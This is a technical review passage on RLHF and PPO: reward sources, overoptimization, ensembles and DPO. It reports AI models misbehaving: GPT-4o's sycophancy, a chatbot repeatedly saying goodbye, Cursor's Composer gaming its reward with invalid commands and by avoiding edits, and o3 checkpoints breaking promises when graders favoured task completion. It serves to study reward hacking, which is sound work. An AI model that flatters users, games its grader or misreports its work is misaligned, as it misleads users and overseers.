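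The batch size, minibatch size and clipping band were the same as InstructGPT's. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. A PPO round for the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 rounds took about 18 to 37 hours, much less than the week it took to collect a batch of labels.

Llama 2-Chat scored higher than ChatGPT on its own reward models after the third version, before any PPO. Most of the measured progress therefore came from fresh labels and rejection sampling. *Llama 2* doesn't compare fresh labels with an equal number of old ones, so it adds no controlled evidence that fresh labels help PPO.

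### Hearts, thumbs and GPT-4o

Meta used none of its users' data for Llama 2. Yet a deployed chatbot has far more users than any company has annotators, and they react to its responses without pay. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how far such reactions can serve as a reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They optimized with a best-of-four sampling method, not PPO, and compared three policies in a live test:

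| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both optimized policies asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

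The reward model predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, because hearts measure warmth and good moods better than they measure helpfulness.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had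 looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small live test liked it, and OpenAI gave that result more weight. Such live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Those ratings were now also part of the reward, so a good result was to be expected and was little evidence that the ratings were a sound target. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

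It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI released several changes together, published no experiment that removed them one by one, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also did not name its reinforcement learning algorithm, so the episode is evidence about rewards but not about PPO in particular.

Nie and colleagues found user reactions too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, so they used paid annotators' comparisons to guide reinforcement learning. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Users' recent conversations were also valuable as prompts. In a live test, a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier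 models. Engagement was Meta's goal, but it measures benefit to the user no better than heart reactions do.

Users also reply in words, which carry more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and two papers from 2026 use methods other than PPO to learn from these replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does so without a reward model. If a user writes that an answer ignored the question, a model that sees this complaint can usually give a better answer, so the method trains the model to answer as it would have if it had known the complaint in advance. But one message can mix a real correction with a passing wish. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* therefore splits each message into parts and decides which should change the model's default behaviour, which should apply only in certain conditions, and which should not reinforce anything.

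### Updates within hours

Code editors can observe what users do with a suggestion, as well as what they think of it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025, turn this choice directly into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

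0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the best policy stays silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that.

The system has no learned reward model that could become outdated, but the policy gradient still requires samples from the current policy. Cursor therefore releases new checkpoints throughout the day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, which provide plenty of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users were interrupted less often. Jackson and colleagues describe a plain policy gradient and do not mention PPO.

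By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours, including automatic tests of each new checkpoint before its release. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The post does not name the algorithm.

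Composer learned two ways to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally left responses with invalid tool commands out of the training data, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those responses as failures. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in a simulated test, because people who need working code complain. That is plausible for invalid commands, but less so for flattery, which may please the users who receive it.

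### AI judges and written rubrics

A language model can also replace the human rater. The developer gives it a prompt, two responses and an instruction such as "choose the better answer", and uses its choice as the label. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used this method for harmlessness, with a model comparing responses against written principles. People still supplied the helpfulness labels. The helpful starting models were trained with the same process that Bai and colleagues had used, which included PPO.

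A rubric splits the standard into separate criteria. For a recipe request from someone with a nut allergy, a rubric might give 5 points for leaving out nuts, 3 for complete steps and 2 for staying under half an hour. A judge model checks each item, and a quick, nut-free recipe with a missing step gets 7 points. To change the standard, the developer edits the rubric and scores the responses again, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons would need new labels. But a quality missing from the rubric earns no points, so the policy can lose it during training without lowering its score.

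Language model judges don't go out of date as labels do, because they can evaluate the newest responses immediately, but they may not agree with people. In tests for *Llama 2*, GPT-4 picked the same response as Meta's annotators in 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness reward model. GPT-4 still did better than two public reward models, despite having no training on these annotators' choices.

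Low figures like these partly reflect the noise in human labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of comparisons. Before any training on this data, their reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, but it matched the annotators on 66.8% of the pairs where all three agreed. Training on single, unchecked labels raised the first figure to only 60.2% but the second to 71.0%, so a test against single labels would have missed most of the improvement. A reward model with 59% agreement may therefore be much better than that figure suggests, and triple labeling is worth paying for in test data but not necessarily in training data. The annotators judged how engaging a response was, which is a matter of taste, so the result may not hold for factual accuracy.

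A judge can also be biased in one direction, and more data will not remove that bias. GPT-4 preferred the final Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters were close to evenly split, preferring Llama 2-Chat in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and calling 31.5% ties. The two tests used different prompts, so the judge may account for only part of the gap. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of 2026, so its scores are poor evidence of how well current judges would do.

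### Cost, freshness and bias

| Source of feedback | Cost | Typical delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | wages for every label | about a week | the raters' tastes and the instructions they receive |
| Reactions in a chatbot | almost nothing per reaction, but few users react | the time between releases | pleasant responses over useful ones |
| Users' actions in a code editor | little per action, but a system for constant releases | 1.5 to 5 hours | whatever avoids a rejection, including doing less |
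| AI judges and rubrics | computing time | almost none | the judge's own errors and gaps in the written criteria |

Frequent updates help most when the feedback signal is close to the goal. A programmer who keeps an edit has probably found it useful, so frequent updates on that signal mostly help. With hearts or thumbs, faster updates would only make the policy start flattering users sooner. Paid raters are slow and expensive, but a company can instruct them to penalize flattery, which it cannot ask of its users. That is a good reason to keep raters' comparisons as the main reward, as Meta did for its character chatbots, and to use cheaper signals for choosing prompts and finding faults. With any mix of signals, at least one test before release has to use a measure that is not in the reward.

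Developers used PPO with fresh human labels for ChatGPT, Anthropic's assistants and the last stage of Llama 2-Chat. The results on user signals come from other algorithms, or from companies that did not name their algorithm. The biases in the table come from the feedback, so they would affect a PPO policy too. The side effects are less certain to be the same size with PPO. For example, the 16% loss of helpfulness in the test with hearts came from picking the best of four samples, and PPO might optimize the same reward more or less strongly.

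## When the policy exploits its reward model (2022 to 2026)

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still produce a bad policy. The held-out responses are a fixed sample, whereas PPO keeps generating new responses and raises the probability of any that score well, even if they are bad. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, people's approval fell while the reward model's predicted approval kept rising, but human judgements were too expensive to study the decline in detail. From 2022, researchers used a second, larger reward model in place of human judges, which let them fit formulas to overoptimization and compare remedies.

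### Why optimization finds errors

Think of a response's score as its true quality X plus an error Z. If the two are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a response with score s has an expected quality of

E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 1. A stronger optimizer finds responses with higher scores, which have larger errors as well as higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

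In this simple picture, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every human comparison, the reward model may learn to score length itself. PPO will then lengthen answers far beyond any in the data, where extra length doesn't improve them. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this type to cause most of the decline.

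### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

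One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million weights scored the answer "A sponge" at 0.23 and a description of a tornado at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34. The proxy's highest-scoring answer was the sponge when the policy wrote 10 answers and the tornado when it wrote 100.

Single prompts like this one follow no smooth trend, but the averages do. For PPO, the gain in gold score over the starting policy fits

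R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast errors erode it. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The derivative is zero at log d = α/β − 1, where the gain peaks, and the gain is back to zero at log d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and the gain disappears at about 55 nats:

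| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 36 | 55 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −1.51 |

The curve is flat near its top, so stopping anywhere between 4 and 16 nats loses at most a tenth of the possible gain. Larger proxy reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

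More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did not work as well as collecting four times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for dataset size. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The larger policy, with six billion weights, gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

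The exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall, and it cannot hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the ground truth. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

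A KL divergence that is safe for one method is not necessarily safe for another. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.8 nats when n is 16. PPO needs a much larger divergence to reach the same gain, partly because it also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward.

The gold model also doesn't measure the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. If labelers prefer flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices scores those answers highly, and the experiment counts a flattering policy as a success. Such an experiment would therefore miss a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, to the extent that it came from users' ratings.

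### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty in all but one experiment, in which they compared penalties of different sizes. At any given divergence from the initial policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score the same. The penalty also made the divergence level off sooner, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early.

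A KL penalty can still be useful because, in a run of fixed length, it determines how far the policy has moved by the end. This may be why people rated InstructGPT best with a small penalty. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on their PPO settings. They noticed that PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the policy's drift indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

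### Longer answers

Length is an easy feature for a policy to exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared reward model scores before and after PPO within each bin. Longer responses cannot explain the gain within bins.

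| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of the gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | human labels | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | upvotes on a website | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | synthetic, from prompts for good and bad answers | 59 and 94 | 27% |

The share for Stack is higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit. These percentages describe the reward model's score, not people's opinions. In the 2020 summarization project, length explained a smaller part of people's preference for the trained policy.

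Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model about as often as they preferred ordinary PPO to it. The rates were 56% for the length-only policy and 58% for ordinary PPO on WebGPT, 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained only on length won more often with answers averaging 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, that policy's win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with real detail. If so, a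 KL penalty can improve quality when the reward is this crude, though it did not in the experiments with a gold model.

Changes to PPO reduced the growth in answer length but never eliminated it. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges then preferred ordinary PPO 55% of the time. The main fault was in the reward models. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned mostly to favour longer answers from these labels.

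### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal a response that exploits one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores. Suppose the five models score a sound response at 1.5 each, and a strange one at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0:

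| Combined score | Sound response | Strange response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Lowest of the five | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The mean rewards the strange response because of a single faulty score, while both cautious rules reject it.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model and mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced PPO's overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a small KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it without notably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

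Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all their members share. Five reward models trained on the WebGPT labels, for example, would probably all favour long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that several kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste's did. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, which still includes any bias they share.

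### Leaving out doubtful scores

Another approach keeps one reward model and ignores its least reliable scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that a reward model for computer code was more reliable at high and low scores than at middling ones. Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by score and trains on a selection. One version picks the best response half the time and the worst otherwise. Another picks the best half the time and otherwise one of the rest at random. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that each policy solved at its first attempt, as judged by running tests:

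| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.2 | 15.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 78.1 | 25.2 |
| PPO with several responses per prompt | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best only | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best and worst | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| PF-PPO, best and random | 82.9 | 33.0 |

Keeping only the best responses removed nearly all of PPO's benefit, because the policy also needs bad examples to learn what to avoid. The better version of the filter solved about four more of HumanEval's 164 problems and five more of the 160 contest problems than PPO with several responses per prompt, which is the fair baseline. These figures use each method's best result from five passes over the training prompts. In a wider test with a different model, PF-PPO beat ordinary PPO by 2.3 percentage points on logic and 1.7 on following instructions, but only matched it on 3,933 coding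 tasks.

Removing noise may not explain all of the gain. On mathematics problems, PF-PPO also beat ordinary PPO when the reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, which left little noise to remove. Sampling several responses per prompt may have helped there. The method has a further weakness for chat models, because exploits accumulate among the highest-scoring responses, so the top-ranked one may be the least trustworthy.

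### A critic that ignores noise

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic to deal with errors in the reward. An ordinary critic learns to predict the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. VRPO adds random noise to the critic's internal representation of the text and penalizes the amount of information that gets through. This favours features that strongly predict the reward over incidental ones. Two further losses, computed with a frozen part of a language model, keep the representation tied to the meaning of the text.

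GAE with λ below 1 relies on the critic's predictions, so a better critic can offset some of the errors in the reward. But if the critic has learned to predict an error, that error also enters the advantage estimates.

Zhu and colleagues trained customer-service chatbots against a learned reward model and tested them in conversations with GPT-4o. Under PPO and GRPO, responses grew much longer and average scores fell to 40% and 36% by the end of training. VRPO kept responses at about 95 tokens and ended at 84%. The paper also reports a rise from 85.9% before training to 88.1%, but the policy seems to have lost that gain by the end of the run, so VRPO's main benefit here was preventing a collapse.

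Other tests used mathematics and science questions and treated the majority answer among several samples as correct. These rewards are noisy but involve no learned reward model. A Qwen model with seven billion weights averaged 22.4% on seven benchmarks before training, 20.6% after PPO, and 25.1% after VRPO.

### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues also extended their formula to repeated retraining on fresh comparisons, with k rounds that each cover an equal share of the total distance d:

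R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to 55 nats gains nothing, but four rounds would gain 5.1, almost four times the peak of a single run. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round continues from the previous round's policy. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a gold model as the labeler. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, policies that drifted beyond about 200 nats ended with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at such distances for every tested method of choosing the training comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization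 remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest comparisons or a sample of constant size. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models narrowed the gap between combining reward models and training one on all the data.

Gao's formula correctly predicts that each extra round adds less, but it assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which turned out to work poorly. Policies trained this way started with the previous round's flaws and low entropy, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the supervised model each round was the most robust choice, which supports Anthropic's decision in 2022 to train its policies from scratch every week. The simulation used small models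 and a labeler whose standards never change, so it is weak evidence of how many rounds a real chatbot needs.

### What models learn about their graders

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it, because PPO reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable model might instead infer what its grader rewards and act on that. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws could stop holding once models can manipulate the reward deliberately. Research on this question in 2026 concerns reinforcement learning generally, including training with verifiable rewards, not just learned reward models.

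Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect it when the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code, called list comprehensions, while the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

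grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Using two opposing copies prevents a false result when the documents only make one style more familiar.

The team applied this test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed near zero, so the models had not simply become more responsive to all instructions.

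The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without that tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended strongly on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or finishing the task, while the early checkpoint's behaviour changed little.

The researchers checked the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Such training can thus widen the gap, but a model without it can also have a sizable one. The o3 checkpoints are not the released model, and the post does not name the algorithm used to train them, so the results do not show that PPO on a learned reward model has the same effect.

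Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to a similar hypothesis.

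If training spreads 10,000 responses evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward on 1,000 responses. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward on only 10. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all 10,000 responses in both cases. More varied training therefore makes it harder for a policy to rely on narrow tricks such as padding its answers, but it could encourage the policy to exploit the grader more generally.

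## Open replications and simpler alternatives (2023 to 2024)

ChatGPT made PPO famous, but few researchers outside the large companies could get it to work on a language model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, blamed a lack of open code, the need to coordinate four networks, and PPO's sensitivity to its settings. Failed runs were so expensive that researchers hesitated to go beyond supervised fine-tuning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, added that it is hard to tell whether a chat model has improved, since judging a single answer can mean checking 800 lines of generated code. A programming bug, a poor learning rate and a bad reward model can therefore all produce results that look the same.

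Some researchers responded by documenting what it took to make PPO work. Others argued that language models did not need it.

### Collapse behind a rising reward

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance ran ordinary PPO on a Chinese version of Llama with seven billion parameters. The reward rose and the training losses leveled off smoothly, as they would in a successful run, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had settled into a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the paper calls pattern collapse.

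Three other measurements did reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply, the responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 90%. All three measurements are easy to record and need no human judge. These changes can warn of a problem but don't prove there is one, because length and perplexity also shifted early in the runs that stayed stable.

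The team then tested possible remedies. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation, one of the code additions that Engstrom and colleagues had studied in PPO for robots, made no difference. Normalizing and clipping the rewards worked better:

r_new = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

With δ = 0.3 the run stayed stable for a while, but the warning signs kept increasing, so the clipping had probably only delayed the collapse. Only a penalty on the KL divergence or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty because the entropy bonus worked only with carefully chosen settings. Their coefficient of 0.05 was 50 times the one used at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues, who thought they could have dropped the penalty altogether. Anthropic may have needed the penalty less because its model was larger, with 52 billion weights, and larger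 reward models tolerate more optimization.

The stable version, PPO-max, combines these choices:

1. Normalize and clip the rewards, using the mean and variance of past rewards.
2. Deduct a KL penalty at every token.
3. Start the critic as a copy of the reward model, and train it alone before the policy starts to change.
4. Clip the critic's loss, and limit the size of the overall gradient.
5. Learn only from a small store of recent responses.
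6. Mix in ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT did.

PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons tested all six choices together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. According to the paper, PPO-max was designed more for stability than for the best final performance.

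### Twenty-five details and three model sizes

Huang and colleagues chose an easier target, OpenAI's 2020 summaries of Reddit posts, because short summaries are quick to generate and to judge. They trained open Pythia models of three sizes with four random seeds each, and used one learning rate throughout. They list 25 details of the data and code. Several of them concern the end-of-sequence token:

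- Programmers often use this token as padding as well, to bring texts in a batch to equal length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop, and its summaries run on.
- The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-sequence token. For one summary the score there was 0.65, while the values at earlier tokens went as low as −7.04. Code that reads the score one position too early trains the policy on noise.
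- A summary that reaches the length limit without this token has no valid score. The code gives it a fixed −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time.

Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights give a token a slightly different probability each time, so the importance ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The team also initialized the critic from the reward model and normalized the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

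Larger models did better at every stage:

| Weights | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best of the largest PPO-trained policies to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, but they also won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

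Two of the four smallest policies failed, drifting about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and writing strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, although these runs had earned more reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. PPO had increased the reward as intended. The runs failed because the reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than not. PPO therefore needs an accurate reward model as well as correct code.

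### The case for plain REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, argued that PPO solves a problem that fine-tuned language models do not have. A robot's policy starts out random, so its gradients are noisy and a large update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy and destructive updates should be rare.

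The team tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. The best value of λ in GAE was 1, which relies least on the critic's predictions, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping acted on less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and removing it did no harm. The policies in these tests changed slowly between batches, so clipping may still help when a developer takes many steps on the same samples.

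If the critic and the clipping contribute so little, the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE may be enough, with the whole response treated as one action. It still needs a good baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, samples k responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

∇J ≈ (1/k) Σ_i [R(x, y_i) − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(x, y_j)] ∇log π_θ(y_i | x)

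Here R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the best response's advantage is 3 minus the average of the other three rewards (1.67), or 1.33. The worst response's advantage is −1.33, and the middle two have advantages of 0. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient is correct on average. GRPO, a related method, includes the response's own reward in the baseline. RLOO needs no critic, so it keeps only three networks in memory, but it has to generate more responses per prompt.

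Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with models of about seven billion weights. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
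| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO's lead over PPO comes partly from its extra responses. REINFORCE with a running average used no extra responses and still beat PPO on all three tasks. But the PPO runs look weak. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, which makes those runs a poor test of PPO. The summaries, where PPO was three points behind plain REINFORCE, are probably a better guide to the real difference. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study overoptimization, so it is unclear whether RLOO exploits a faulty reward model more or less than PPO does.

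### DPO and its derivation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, went further and removed both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the familiar formula for the best policy under PPO's KL-penalized reward:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible responses, so computing it is impractical. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

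r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing π_best with the policy in training turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy itself:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

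Each update makes the chosen response y_c more likely and the rejected response y_r less likely. The update is larger when the policy's implied score, β log (π_θ/π_ref), is higher for y_r than for y_c.

In the example of two greetings, 73% of labelers prefer "Hello" to "Hi", and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The average loss is smallest when the difference inside σ is 1. With β = 0.1, this makes "Hello" about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as "Hi". PPO's objective has the same optimal policy when the reward gap is 1 and β is the same.

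The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as PPO's usual reward model does. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different policies when the comparisons cover few of the possible responses.

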